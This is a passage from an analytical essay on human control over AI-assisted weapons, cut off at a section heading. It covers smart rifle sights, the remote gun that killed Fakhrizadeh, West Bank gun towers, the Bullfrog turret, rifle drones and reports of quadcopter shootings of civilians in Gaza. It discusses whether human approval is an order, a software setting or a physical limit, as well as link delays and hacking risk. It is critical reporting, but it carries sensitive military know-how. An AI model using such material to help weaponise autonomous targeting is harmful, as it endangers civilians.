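The makers argue that better timing is also safer. A rifle that fires only when it is likely to hit sends fewer bullets past the target, and Army Technology's profile of Smart Shooter claims that this reduces collateral damage. The argument is strong when the target is a drone, because every bullet that misses comes down somewhere, possibly on the base or town the soldier is protecting.

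Adam Fraser, IWI's chief product manager, told Benson and Novoselsky that trigger work is one of the hardest parts of shooting, especially under stress, and that removing it lets the user concentrate on the target. If he is right, the soldier might judge better as well as shoot better, because he or she would have more attention left to notice a raised hand or a child.

Critics of military AI reply that accuracy is not the only problem. Eran Toch of Tel Aviv University told The Washington Post that the AI systems that helped the Israeli army strike in Gaza on a new scale failed to account adequately for the risk to civilians. He said civilian deaths and the wider humanitarian crisis are "not necessarily stuff you can put ...". Toch was talking about systems that support a whole bombing campaign, and a rifle sight works on a far smaller scale, but part of his criticism also applies to SMASH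 and Arbel. Both calculate the chance of a hit, but neither maker claims that its system determines whether the person deserves to be shot at or who is standing behind them.

The two sides are mostly talking about different deaths. A system that improves aim should prevent some deaths from stray bullets, but it also makes a soldier more likely to hit a farmer mistaken for a fighter. Whether it reduces these deaths overall depends on which mistake is more common. The makers' hit rates don't show this, because a hit on the farmer counts as a success.

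### When the sight ranks the targets

In January 2026, according to Egozi, Smart Shooter's head of research and development, Sharone Aloni, described a further step in which the company's AI helps soldiers by "automatically prioritizing and engaging the most critical threat at the moment of firing". But according to the same article, "the shooter designates the target".

This could mean that the sight ranks the objects it has recognised and suggests one, which the soldier then locks onto or ignores. It could also mean that the soldier pulls the trigger with several drones in view and the computer chooses which one to shoot. The words "at the moment of firing" fit the second reading better, but the first is more likely because it fits nearly everything else the company has said, including Mor's assurance in July 2026 that the fighter will always decide whom to shoot. The sentence about prioritising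 may just be loose marketing.

On the first reading, the soldier still selects a suggested target, at least in the sense that matters for US policy. It is harder to say whether the soldier really chose it. Accepting a suggestion can be a real choice if the person can see the alternatives and has a reason to accept. Article 36 wanted operators to know why a system had suggested an object as a target, but a box shows only where the object is. A soldier looking at a drone against the sky can often work out the reason unaided, although the box won't show whose drone it is.

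Time pressure makes this harder. If five drones are approaching, a soldier who stops to check the computer's ranking loses the seconds that the ranking was supposed to save. The feature is therefore most useful to soldiers who do the least choosing themselves because they usually accept its first suggestion.

On the second reading, the soldier permits a shot without knowing which object it will hit. An interviewee in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *What are the implications of new and emerging technologies, including AI* asks whether a human in the loop approves the use of a weapon system or every action it takes. Here the soldier would be approving something in between. The rifle could still count as semi-autonomous under US policy, because five drones flying together might be considered a target group that the soldier had selected.

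This may be acceptable for drones. All five are attacking and the soldier wants to shoot them all, so the computer only chooses the order. "Most critical" also has a fairly clear meaning, such as the drone that will arrive first, which software can estimate from distance and speed.

With people, the order can determine who dies, because the others may surrender or run after the first shot. It is also unclear what would make one person the most critical threat. The nearest man may be trying to surrender while another, further away, is reaching for a weapon, and telling them apart requires judging what each intends. Egozi's article doesn't explain how the sight ranks targets or whether it ranks people at all. But in August 2025 Smart Shooter announced an order from the Asia-Pacific region for hundreds of its SMASH 3000 sights, to be used against ground targets as well as drones.

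## Remote-controlled guns on the ground

A remote weapon station is a motorised gun mount that an operator aims and fires from elsewhere. The operator sees only what the cameras show and can stop the gun only by sending it a signal. A soldier firing a SMASH or Arbel rifle sees the target and anyone nearby directly, and can stop the next shot by letting go of the trigger.

### An operator in another country

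On 27 November 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun in a parked pickup truck killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's top nuclear scientist, as he drove to his country house east of Tehran with his wife beside him. The gun's operator was more than 1,000 miles away and controlled it over a satellite link, according to Bergman and Fassihi (2021), in *How a robot killed Iran’s nuke scientist*, a report for The New York Times. Iran Times (2021) reports that the operator was in Israel, in front of a video screen.

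The two reporters interviewed American, Israeli and Iranian officials. Israel had not commented on the killing when Israel Hayom's *Was AI used to assassinate Iranian nuclear mastermind* (2021) summarised their findings. The technical details therefore come from officials' accounts, and the figures are best read as estimates.

Bergman and Fassihi put the delay at about 1.6 seconds, which includes the time for the picture to reach the operator and for his command to go back, but not his reaction time. Distance explains little of this. A radio signal covers 1,000 miles in about five thousandths of a second, and even a round trip through a high-orbiting communications satellite takes only about half a second. Handling the video presumably took up most of the rest.

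A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 22 metres during a 1.6-second delay, so an operator who aimed at the car's position on the screen would have hit the road behind it. Software corrected the aim for the delay, the car's speed and the shaking of the gun.

TrackingPoint and SMASH rifles delay a shot to make it more accurate. In Iran, the delay only made the shot harder, and the software compensated for it. According to the published account, a person chose the target and decided to fire, while the computer calculated where to point the gun.

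The gun fired 15 rounds, none of which hit Fakhrizadeh's wife. The first burst struck the front of the car, which swerved and stopped. The operator then adjusted the aim and fired again. Between bursts, he could see the result and decide whether to continue, although the picture he saw was always slightly delayed.

The correction worked because a car's path over the next second or two is fairly easy to predict, but a passenger's movements are harder to predict. Ali Fadavi, a deputy commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that Fakhrizadeh's wife was only 25 centimetres from her husband. She could have leaned across that gap in half a second. The operator would not have seen her move until the picture reached him, and his order to stop would then have had to travel back to the gun. A gun in the middle of a burst would have kept firing for at least 1.6 seconds after she moved, plus his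 reaction time.

Her survival is good evidence that the gun was accurate, but much weaker evidence that the operator could have protected her if she had moved at the wrong moment.

### The facial recognition claim

Iranian officials first described gunmen at the scene, and later a gun with no operator present. According to Iran Times, the New York Times investigation found that Iran's later account was mostly correct.

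Iran's claim that the gun used facial recognition remains in dispute. Fadavi said in December 2020 that the gun had used artificial intelligence and focused on Fakhrizadeh's face. Iranian investigators also credited facial recognition with sparing his wife. Bergman and Fassihi attributed this explanation to the investigators, but other coverage soon dropped the attribution. Futurism, for example, stated as fact that facial recognition software had helped ensure the rifle targeted only the scientist.

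Futurism reports that the truck exploded after the attack but that the blast failed to destroy the gun system beyond recognition, so the investigators could examine what was left. But they seem to have inferred the software from the accuracy of the shots, and a skilled operator with a steady gun could have been just as accurate. The first burst also hit the front of the car below the windscreen, which doesn't fit well with a gun that was following a face. Iranian security officials had a motive to describe the weapon as extraordinary, since they had failed to protect a man they knew was in danger.

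The gun may therefore have used facial recognition, but there is little evidence for it. Even if the gun had it, the software might only have told the operator that the driver was probably Fakhrizadeh, leaving the operator to decide what to do. It might have kept the gun aimed at a face the operator had marked, much as SMASH follows a target. Or it might have blocked the shot unless the face matched, without being able to start shooting itself. In none of these cases would the computer have decided to kill Fakhrizadeh, although some headlines about a "killer robot" suggested it had.

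### Gun towers in the West Bank

In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled guns in the occupied West Bank, at a checkpoint in Hebron and a guard tower above Al-Aroub, a crowded Palestinian refugee camp. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and use AI to track targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). Smart Shooter, the company behind SMASH, makes the system.

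The operators are close by. Soldiers inside a guard tower can fire at selected targets by pressing a button, according to Ynetnews' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, another printing of the same Associated Press story. Such a short link should add very little delay, so the soldier can stop the gun about as quickly as they can react.

People the guns are aimed at describe them as more independent than that. Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old living in the camp, told Euronews (2022) that a soldier who sees a little boy "presses a button or something and it fires by itself". The OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, leaves out the soldier and describes a system that autonomously tracks and fires at targets.

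The Associated Press account is more reliable than the database entry, which a machine wrote from news reports. Abu Hishesh's description is compatible with the Associated Press account. If the tower guns work as SMASH does, the soldier selects someone and gives permission, and the computer aims and times the shot. From the street, this would look like a gun firing by itself. He could not see how the soldier and the computer divided the work, but he thought somebody pressed a button.

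The army told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it was testing the Hebron gun as a remote-controlled way to use approved crowd-dispersal weapons, and that the trial did not include live fire.

Israel says the technology saves both Israeli and Palestinian lives, and there is a reasonable argument for this. A soldier inside a tower is safer from thrown stones than one in the street, and so has less reason to shoot in panic. Accuracy also matters, because a sponge-tipped bullet that bruises a leg can blind or kill someone if it hits the head. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in *Israel Deploys Remote-Controlled Robotic Guns in West Bank* (Mcneil, 2022) that automated systems could reduce violence because they have better aim and no emotions.

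Accuracy helps much less with tear gas. Software can follow one stone-thrower through a crowd and land a canister at his feet, but the gas drifts over everyone around him and into nearby homes. Abu Hishesh said that during almost nightly clashes, the gun fired tear gas up and down the hill while soldiers stormed the camp.

A soldier who risks nothing by firing may also fire more often, so a gun that causes fewer injuries per shot could still cause more in total. Comparing injuries before and after the guns arrived would help settle the argument.

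Residents also say that the guns fire without warning. When a soldier raises a rifle, people have a moment to back away or put up their hands, and they can see whether the soldier has noticed. People below a gun on a tower get fewer such signs. They can't tell whether anyone is watching the screen, and they have no good way to get the operator's attention.

In The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians*, the Hebron activist Issa Amro also objected that the army had put the system in the middle of a heavily populated area with hundreds of people passing, so any fault could affect many of them. He told the Associated Press that residents feared hacking or misuse for which nobody would be held accountable, and resented being test subjects for Israeli companies.

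Hacking is a more serious concern for remote-controlled guns than for the TrackingPoint rifle, which a hacker could not fire unless someone's finger was on the trigger. The operator of a remote gun presses a button and electronics carry the command to the weapon, so anyone who could imitate the command could fire the gun. No evidence has emerged that anyone has done this to the towers, and a short cable inside a guarded building is hard to reach. But the protection depends on securing the system, because the gun can fire without a finger on its trigger.

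The army can also revise its promise not to use live ammunition. Scharre warned that, without international norms, such systems would eventually fire deadly rounds. The army declined to say whether it would install the system elsewhere in the West Bank. In June 2023 Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) referred to Smart Shooter turrets recently installed "in Hebron and Bethlehem". The army may have added a site, or the phrase may refer loosely to Al-Aroub, which lies on the road between the two cities.

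### Bullfrog and its operator

The Bullfrog, from Allen Control Systems (ACS) in Austin, Texas, is a gun mount with cameras and software that turns a standard machine gun into a weapon against drones. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose it for a mobile air defence system that travels on two light vehicles. The prototype contract is worth about $6.2 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026).

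The Marines' system relies mainly on jamming a drone's radio link, but some drones fly without one. Eric B explains in *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* that the Bullfrog is meant to shoot down whatever jamming fails to stop. The US Army and Navy already use the Bullfrog, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). ACS's chief executive told Roaten in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* that the Army also planned a large live test with soldiers for October 2026.

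The Bullfrog turns itself toward a target, whereas the user of a SMASH sight has to swing the rifle onto it. TechSpot reports that the Bullfrog detects, identifies and tracks targets, then presents them to an operator, who approves firing. The operator's part in the attack can therefore be a single button press.

ACS sells the weapon for use against drones, but it can also follow people. TechSpot points to company footage in which the gun switches from objects in the air to targets on the ground, and ACS has confirmed that the Bullfrog can identify and target people. Jeans's Reuters profile of the company mentions another possible use, as a fixed sentry on a perimeter such as the US-Mexico border, where much of what moves is people on foot.

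So it matters a good deal whether the gun can fire without approval. The published descriptions don't agree:

- A human presses a button to fire. ACS said that it automates the aiming and that humans stay in full control (Mathews (2025), in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*, reports both).
- The gun has autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but an operator authorises every engagement, according to Eric B.
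- The system is "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop", in the words of Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*.
- It can detect, track, identify and defeat drones autonomously. This is the company's own description of a 2024 test, in Defense and Munitions' *Allen Control Systems successfully demonstrates Bullfrog counter-drone robotic gun system*.

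If Sengupta is using "on the loop" in its usual sense, the gun can fire without approval unless somebody stops it.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from marketing. A company has reason to stress autonomy when it wants to impress generals and human control when a reporter asks about killer robots. But most of these descriptions are compatible if the gun can run the whole attack by itself and its users normally set it to wait for approval.

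The need for operator approval is most likely a software setting, and ACS's own explanation supports this reading. After The Register reported on the gun, the company told the publication that the Bullfrog has "robust software protections" against fully autonomous engagement of designated targets, including human combatants. The mount may have a hardware lock as well, but ACS had every reason to mention one when responding to that concern.

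### What one approval covers

An operator who approves "every engagement" approves each attack on a target, and the computer then fires as many rounds as the attack takes or as its settings allow. TechSpot says that a person authorises each shot, but this can't be literally true of a machine gun that fires 850 rounds a minute. At that rate, the burst of about half a dozen rounds that Jeans saw bring down a drone would take less than half a second.

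The position is less clear with several targets. Defense and Munitions reports ACS's claim that the Bullfrog shot down all seven drones within its range at an Army exercise. An operator might have approved each of the seven attacks in turn, or approved the whole swarm once and let the gun fire at one drone after another. Approving the swarm once would be faster and, against drones over an empty training area, probably harmless. Against seven people, it would mean that the gun kept shooting even if the others put up their hands after the first fell.

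Armies have a good reason to let software aim and fire once a person has approved the target, because it may hit from farther away. In November 2026 the British arms company BAE Systems described a test at sea in which a human operator identified a boat as a threat and authorised an attack, and software then aimed and fired a remote gun. The software hit from about one kilometre, while a former Royal Marine working the same gun by hand had to come within about 500 metres for similar results, according to Bahtic (2026), in *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat*. This was the maker's own demonstration, with a single marine for comparison, but the result is plausible because it is very hard to shoot accurately from a fast boat.

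Doubling the range keeps the crew further from danger, but the person judging whether a boat is hostile may also be twice as far from it. Better aim does not make that judgement easier, although a good camera might.

An operator's approval can also remain in force after the reason for it has gone. If the operator has to keep a button pressed, letting go withdraws approval, and a well-designed gun would also stop if the link broke. If one press is enough, the gun carries on until it finishes or receives an order to stop. Over a link as slow as the one in Iran, a gun that fires as fast as the Bullfrog could shoot about 23 rounds after a child stepped into view and before that order arrived, even if the operator reacted instantly. The Bullfrog's crew work from inside the vehicle or from a remote console, so their link should normally be much faster.

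### A rule, a setting or a physical limit

An army can require human approval by ordering the crew not to let the gun fire alone, although the gun is still able to. Software can also require approval by making the gun wait for a command, as ACS describes. The strictest arrangement is a switch that a person has to operate and the software can't bypass, so the computer can't fire the gun on its own.

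In ordinary use, these guns would all work the same way, with a target appearing on the screen and a person pressing a button. They differ in how easily that arrangement can be changed. A commander can withdraw an order in seconds. A setting can be changed by anyone with access, which could mean the crew, a technician or the manufacturer, depending on how the system is set up. A software update could change it on every gun at once. Removing a physical limit requires altering each gun, which takes time and leaves traces an inspector could find.

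A software fault could fire a gun that is restrained only by an order or a setting, even if everyone involved followed the rules. With a true physical limit, the same fault might point the gun at the wrong person but could not fire it. A remote gun can only come close to having such a limit, because some circuit has to carry the operator's command, but a simple circuit with one job is much easier to check than the program that recognises drones.

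There are good reasons to make human approval a setting rather than a physical limit. Several drones can arrive within seconds of each other, and a crew that has to approve each shot may be too slow. If the operator is wounded or the link fails, a gun that can't fire on its own no longer protects anyone. Armed forces already let some weapons fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a commander on a ship in open water might sensibly choose the same for drones. With a physical limit on the gun, the commander couldn't make that choice.

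But the Bullfrog can also track people, and a setting that is sensible at sea remains available when the same gun stands beside a road. ACS could restrict automatic fire to aircraft, but the gun would then rely on its software to tell a drone from everything else, including a person on a rooftop with the sky behind them. A physical limit avoids that risk because it doesn't depend on the software identifying the target correctly.

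However, no physical limit can make the person think before pressing. TechSpot argues that the final button press means little when AI has selected, tracked and recommended the target. This goes too far for a drone against an empty sky, where the operator can see what the gun is aiming at. It is more convincing for a figure on the ground 800 metres away, whom the operator may know only as a box on a screen. ACS says that more than 40 soldiers qualified on the Bullfrog in under 30 minutes. That may well be enough time to learn the controls, but it leaves little time to learn when the software makes mistakes, which somebody must understand to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

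Whether approval is a rule or a limit built into the gun matters in practice when other armed forces buy it. ACS has signed a contract to supply Bullfrogs to the armed forces of South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A US Marine rule requiring approval would not bind either of them. A setting that requires it would protect people in front of those guns only as long as the buyers leave it on or ACS prevents them from turning it off.

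## Drones that carry guns

A gun drone is a remote-controlled gun that flies. As with the Bullfrog, the operator watches a screen and fires over a link. Unlike the Bullfrog, which sits on a vehicle, the drone drifts with the wind, tilts to hold its position and recoils with every shot.

Even a slight tilt can spoil the aim. At 100 metres, turning the gun by a seventh of a degree moves the point of aim by 25 centimetres, so a shot meant for the middle of the chest could miss or hit an arm instead.

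The operator can't easily time a shot around the drone's movements, because the video link adds a delay to their reaction time. Software on the drone gets the picture sooner and can release the shot while the aim is still right. A hunter could avoid needing this help by resting the rifle on a log, but a hovering drone can't brace the gun against anything.

The software acts on a newer picture than the operator sees. If a child runs in front of the target, the gun may fire before she appears on the operator's screen.

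### From an Army helicopter to TIKAD and Songar

In 2009 the US Army was preparing to test the Autonomous Rotorcraft Sniper System, a small uncrewed helicopter that carried a sniper rifle. Despite the name, a soldier on the ground near the target would aim and fire with an Xbox controller while the helicopter was controlled from a separate station, according to The Register's *Flying-rifle robocopter*. Software would correct for vibration and the bullet's drop. Before the tests, the Army expected that soldiers without advanced marksmanship skills would be able to kill with the first shot at several hundred metres. The helicopter doesn't appear to have entered service.

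Veterans of Israeli special forces founded Duke Robotics in 2014 and built a much smaller gun drone, TIKAD. Hsu writes in *Israeli Military Veterans Built a Sniper Drone* that Israeli special forces probably made history in 2015 by shooting a target with a sniper rifle on a commercial drone the company had adapted. That drone could fly for only five minutes. Hsu doesn't say where this happened or who the target was, so the claim is hard to check.

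Duke's chief executive, Raziel Atuar, argued that such a drone would save lives on both sides. He had in mind battles like those in Gaza in 2014, when commanders facing gunmen in a building with families inside could shell it, perhaps killing the families, or send soldiers to clear it room by room. He thought a drone that shot only the gunmen would be better than either. Atuar also told Hsu that the human operator alone decides whether to engage, but software could still choose the moment to fire after the operator gives permission.

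Israel's defence ministry placed initial orders, and around 2018 it gave the Israeli press a video of soldiers firing one of Duke's drones at a shooting range. In 2021 Duke joined with the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems to develop and sell TIKAD, according to NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024). *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a study for Brown University's Costs of War project, cites a trade report that the two companies were working on a gun drone called Bird of Prey by July 2025.

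In 2019, the Turkish company Asisguard unveiled Songar, a drone with a machine gun. A burst can make up for unsteady aim because some of the rounds will probably hit. Precise timing then matters less, but more bullets miss. Asisguard has since offered versions with grenade launchers.

### SMASH Dragon

Smart Shooter unveiled SMASH Dragon in January 2022. The system mounts the company's SMASH sight and an infantry weapon under a small drone and sends the sight's view to the operator. A company source told Lappin and Binnie that the user identifies a target, alone or with the software's guidance, and locks onto it. SMASH then tracks the target and "synchronises the shot release".

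The company had finished live-fire tests by then and said the product was at an advanced stage of development. It later denied to NPR that the Israeli military was using the drone. It isn't clear who, if anyone, uses it.

The four questions about who decides what get only partial answers from these statements and from the company's brochure, Smart Shooter's *SMASH DRAGON*:

| Question | What the company has made public | What remains unknown |
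| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the person mark? | One object in the video | Whether the operator would notice the lock moving to someone else |
| What did the person permit? | A shot, through a remote trigger | Whether one pull permits several shots, and how long the permission lasts |
| What did the machine choose? | The moment of the shot | How far the software also steers the gun |
| Who could still stop it, and until when? | Nothing specific | The link's delay, whether letting go cancels the shot, and what happens if the link fails |

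The unknown in the third row matters because a soldier with a SMASH rifle can also stop a shot by pointing the rifle elsewhere. According to the brochure, algorithms "direct the weapon" as well as time the shot. If this means that software aims the gun, the operator can control the shot only through the trigger.

A drone might lose its link to the operator after the operator has permitted a shot but before its aim has settled. A cautious design would treat the lost link as a withdrawal of permission and hold fire. Another design might treat the permission as still valid and shoot a second later, even if the target had since raised both hands. Smart Shooter mentions "all necessary safety mechanisms" but doesn't explain what they do.

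The company gives a range of up to 300 metres against ground targets. At that distance, a walking person can move about half a metre while the bullet is in the air.

The brochure also promises hits on "unknown targets in an unknown environment". This probably means that the software can follow whatever the operator locks onto, without a stored picture of it. If so, a lock is no evidence that the software has recognised a soldier, or even a weapon. According to NPR, Smart Shooter's video shows the drone locking onto a human-shaped target before firing.

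### Twenty shots in China

The most impressive published shooting by a gun drone comes from China. In January 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that an experimental drone with a standard infantry rifle had hit a human-sized target, a chest board 50 centimetres square, with all 20 of its shots. The drone hovered 10 metres up and 100 metres away. Chen (2026) adds in *Chinese army rifle-wielding drone gets 100% hit rate...* that half the rounds landed within a circle of 11-centimetre radius, about the size of a head.

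The results come from a paper in the Journal of Gun Launch and Control, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Chinese drone scores 100% hits in military tests* (2026). The company Wuhan Guide Infrared developed the drone with the Chinese military's Army Special Operations Academy. Neither has said whether the drone will enter service.

The drone did slightly worse at closer range. Donlon (2026) reports in *Armed drone achieves perfect accuracy in Chinese military tests* that it hit with 19 out of 20 shots at 50 metres. The team blamed the miss on a manufacturing defect in the ammunition and still described the hit rate as 100 percent. They may be right about the cause, but soldiers also use defective ammunition, so the miss should count. Twenty shots is also a small sample. A drone that hit 86 percent of the time would hit with all 20 shots in about one test out of 20.

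A hovering drone scored 39 hits from 40 shots in trials that iHLS's *A Rifle-Carrying Drone That Almost Never Misses* describes as controlled, with ideal conditions. That is a sensible way to start testing. The result is very good shooting for a drone, and strong evidence that movement and recoil no longer rule out accurate single shots.

Using an armed drone is harder in battle. A person running across the line of fire at five metres a second moves about 60 centimetres while the bullet covers 100 metres. The drone would have to aim ahead, and the person might stop or turn. Gusts, smoke and a jammed link would also make the shot harder. A drone hovering 100 metres from a soldier is itself an easy target.

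Shooting at the chest board also didn't test judgement, because it was the only target and everybody knew it was the right one. None of the published accounts explains whether a person fired each shot with a remote trigger or gave permission and let software pick the moment.

Chinese developers have already gone beyond single shots. Around the start of April 2026, Huanqiu's *中国无人飞枪曝光!或重塑步兵作战模式* (2026) described two more gun drones. One smashed a pile of beer bottles at 100 metres with automatic fire, then hit a chest target at 200 metres with all five shots. This was a demonstration for the cameras, and five shots are too few to show much about the drone's accuracy. In a staged battle, one of the gun drones shot down a reconnaissance drone, a four-legged robot with a sniper rifle shot the sentries, and the other gun drone finished off the remaining enemy. The article doesn't explain what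 the human operators did in either demonstration.

### A shotgun drone on the Pentagon's list

In the autumn of 2026 Cerberus MI, a drone that can carry a shotgun or a grenade launcher, joined the US military's list of drones cleared for purchase. Skyborne Technologies, an Australian company with an American branch, makes the drone. InternetUA's *Небесний мисливець. Армія США закуповує дрон, оснащений дробовиком* (2026) reported the clearance on 30 October. Federal buyers can now order the drone without a policy exception, according to Udinmwen's *US military opens door to shotgun-bearing Australian Cerberus MI attack drone* (2026). Cerberus flies back to reload, unlike drones that crash into their targets.

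Clearance for the list confirms that a drone meets federal requirements on cybersecurity, supply chains and procurement law, but not that it shoots well (DroneXL, 2026). Skyborne's announcement included no military trial results or orders, so the headlines about the Pentagon buying the drone were premature.

InternetUA reports that the software calculates where to aim and that the drone is not authorized to select and engage targets without an operator. As with the Bullfrog, the public can't tell whether this restriction is a rule, a setting or a physical limit.

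Software may also help the operator choose targets. Skyborne Technologies announced that, under an earlier contract with the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, a partner firm would add AI target recognition to the Cerberus line. A single soldier can deploy the drone, according to Skyborne Technologies' *Cerberus MI*. In the 2009 helicopter project, the shooter could leave the flying to someone else. A lone Cerberus operator may have to fly, watch for danger, judge the target and permit the shot, and so has more reason to accept the software's suggestions.

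### What witnesses in Gaza report

Palestinians in Gaza have described small drones shooting at people since the first months of the war that began in October 2023. Many of them call the gun drone "the quadcopter". NPR collected accounts from more than a dozen eyewitnesses over five months in 2024. Adeeb Shaqfa said he was walking with his son Saher in Rafah one afternoon, with no fighting nearby, when a drone shot Saher. He said it then shot two men who ran to help and kept firing at everyone who tried.

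The Israeli military told NPR it was unaware of the incident, which it said did not match its directives in any way. It called the claim that it fires indiscriminately at children or other uninvolved people "completely baseless". It did not answer when NPR repeatedly asked whether it used gun drones in Gaza.

Foreign doctors heard similar stories from their patients. Nizam Mamode, a British surgeon who worked at Nasser Hospital in August and September 2024, told a committee of the UK Parliament that day after day he operated on children who described a quadcopter coming down and shooting them. Ahmad Moghrabi, a head surgeon at the same hospital, said a drone shot a nurse in the chest while the two men were taking a break on a balcony. He filmed colleagues rushing the nurse to an operating table. His video supports his account of the wound but doesn't show what fired the shot.

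In June 2026 a UN commission of inquiry accused Israel of deliberately shooting children. The commission determined in its report that quadcopter and sniper fire had killed children, often with a single gunshot. Doctors told the commission that autopsies pointed to carefully aimed shots. Israel's Foreign Ministry called the report a "libelous sham" and said its claims were unverified, according to KIRO 7's *UN-commissioned experts accuse Israel of targeting Gaza children, repeat genocide claim*.

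There is strong evidence that Israeli forces have flown gun drones over Gaza. Israel had bought such drones before the war. Anthony Aguilar, a retired US Special Forces officer, worked in security at aid sites in Gaza in 2025. He told Syed and colleagues that he regularly saw Elbit models there, including over crowds waiting for aid. Depending on the mission, the drones carried a rifle, small bombs, loudspeakers or pepper spray.

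The evidence that these drones shot civilians is also fairly strong. People in different parts of Gaza gave much the same account over many months, and some of them saw the shootings. So many people are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

Individual incidents are much less certain. Small drones often scout for soldiers, so a witness who sees a drone and hears a shot could blame the drone for a hidden rifleman's bullet. Such mistakes are very hard to rule out because Israel has not let foreign journalists or investigators work independently in Gaza. Syed and colleagues, who are sharply critical of Israel, accept that the extent of shooting by drones is still unclear.

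### What the wounds can show

Mimi Syed, an American emergency doctor, and her colleagues have tried to go beyond testimony. Syed documented 18 children with gunshot wounds in August and September 2024. Most had been shot once, in the head, neck, chest or abdomen. The people who brought them in blamed quadcopters in 90 percent of the cases.

This doesn't mean that drones caused 90 percent of the gunshot wounds to children in Gaza. Syed saw dozens more casualties of this kind but had no time to record them properly, and the study describes the 18 as suspected drone cases. In a broader New York Times survey, which the study also cites, 44 of 65 American health workers who had served in Gaza reported seeing multiple children with gunshot wounds to the head or chest. The survey is good evidence that many children were shot, but it doesn't identify the weapon.

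The study examines five of Syed's cases more closely. It identifies the bullets as types that Israeli forces commonly use and that differ from Hamas's usual rifle ammunition. This suggests an Israeli gun, but not necessarily one on a drone, because soldiers on the ground fire the same types.

The wound angles are more informative. In three of the five cases, the study estimates that the bullet came down at an angle of 30 to 60 degrees. In a place as level as Gaza, shots from the ground, or even from a raised position, would normally be much flatter. A rifleman on a roof 20 metres high would have to be within about 35 metres of a child to shoot down at 30 degrees. A drone at 30 metres could fire at any angle in the estimated range from between 17 and 52 metres away, which fits the accounts of drones coming close.

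A scan shows only the bullet's path through the body. The bullet's angle relative to the ground also depends on the child's posture. A level shot can enter the top of the head if a child is bending over to pick something up. One of the three, a four-year-old girl, was playing outside her tent, and her parents found her already on the ground, so her posture when she was shot may be impossible to know.

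All three bullets also stayed in the body. A rifle bullet fired from a drone a few dozen metres away would still be moving at nearly full speed and would often pass straight through a small child's neck. Syed and colleagues answer that a steep path runs through more tissue, and that a bullet can tumble and slow down. They also note that bullets from very far away are more likely to lodge. The bullets could also have been strays from a distant battle, since such bullets slow down and can fall steeply.

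Stray bullets are a poor explanation for the number of such wounds, though they could explain one or two. On some days in August 2024, at least seven children arrived within a few hours with single gunshot wounds to the head. According to the study, Israel had no troops on the ground at the time in the area the children came from. The study, whose authors include a former US Air Force targeting specialist, considers accidental hits on this scale improbable.

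The wounds support the witnesses' accounts but do not prove them. Three estimated angles are too few to show what happened to the other children. The evidence would be stronger if independent forensic experts could examine the original scans and any bullets that surgeons removed.

### No sign of automated aiming

None of this evidence shows that software timed the shots. Their precision isn't proof, because a person with a steady gun and a good camera could hit a child from 40 metres without help with timing. The UN commission's doctors could tell that somebody had aimed carefully, but an autopsy can't show whether a person or a computer fired the shot.

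Some of the testimony fits poorly with automated timing. Khaled Abdel Moneim told NPR that a drone in a camp for displaced people "fired at people randomly" and very heavily. A system that holds fire until it predicts a hit should not fire that way, although he may have seen a different kind of drone, or one with that feature switched off.

The closest thing to a direct claim comes from Euro-Med Monitor, a human rights group in Geneva, which said in early 2024 that Israel was using small armed drones with artificial intelligence against civilians, according to Common Dreams' *Probe Documents Israeli Use of AI-Equipped 'Small Killer Drones' Against Civilians*. But AI on a drone might only help it avoid walls or recognise objects. Syed and colleagues describe small tactical drones in general as having capable fire control systems, but they offer no evidence that such a system timed any shot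 in Gaza. To establish that, investigators would need a captured drone, its recorded data or an operator willing to talk.

In testimony from +972 Magazine that ZNetwork republished, soldiers described a different weapon, drones that drop grenades. They said they often attacked anyone who entered an area the army had declared off limits, although nothing on the ground marked its edge. One soldier said the people they attacked were "definitely not" armed militants. If that is accurate, a commander made the decisive choice before any drone took off.

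Gun drones may be used under similar rules, though these soldiers were not describing drones. If so, having a person control the drone remotely would offer little protection, because the operator could see a boy clearly on the screen and still shoot him for being on the wrong side of an invisible line. Syed and colleagues think the drones themselves are not the main problem, because the cameras should let an operator identify a target about as well as a sniper can, and one bullet endangers fewer bystanders than a bomb.

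The study raises concerns about how few people take part in the decision to fire. Strikes by large military drones usually require a crew, checks on the target and approval from higher up, but a soldier near the front can launch a quadcopter from a rooftop and fire its gun with nobody else watching the video. The study's recommendations include an automatic record of each attack for investigators to examine later. Such a record could also show when the operator pulled the trigger and when the gun fired.

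## Drones that strike after the last human command

The operator of a gun drone normally has a picture of the target when the gun fires, even if it is slightly out of date. A drone that flies into its target and explodes can finish the attack with nobody watching. Its operator may give the last command anywhere from a few seconds to half an hour before the strike.

The longest gaps between the last human command and the strike come with loitering munitions, flying weapons that wait over an area and destroy themselves when they hit a target. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose position nobody knew at launch, as InternetUA points out. Other countries are still adopting such weapons. Two types of German attack drone passed live-fire trials in November 2026, and Germany's procurement office plans the first deliveries before the end of the year, according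 to Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*.

With the last command, the operator may lock the drone onto one object, approve a type of target inside an area, or send out a drone that picks its own target.

### One locked target

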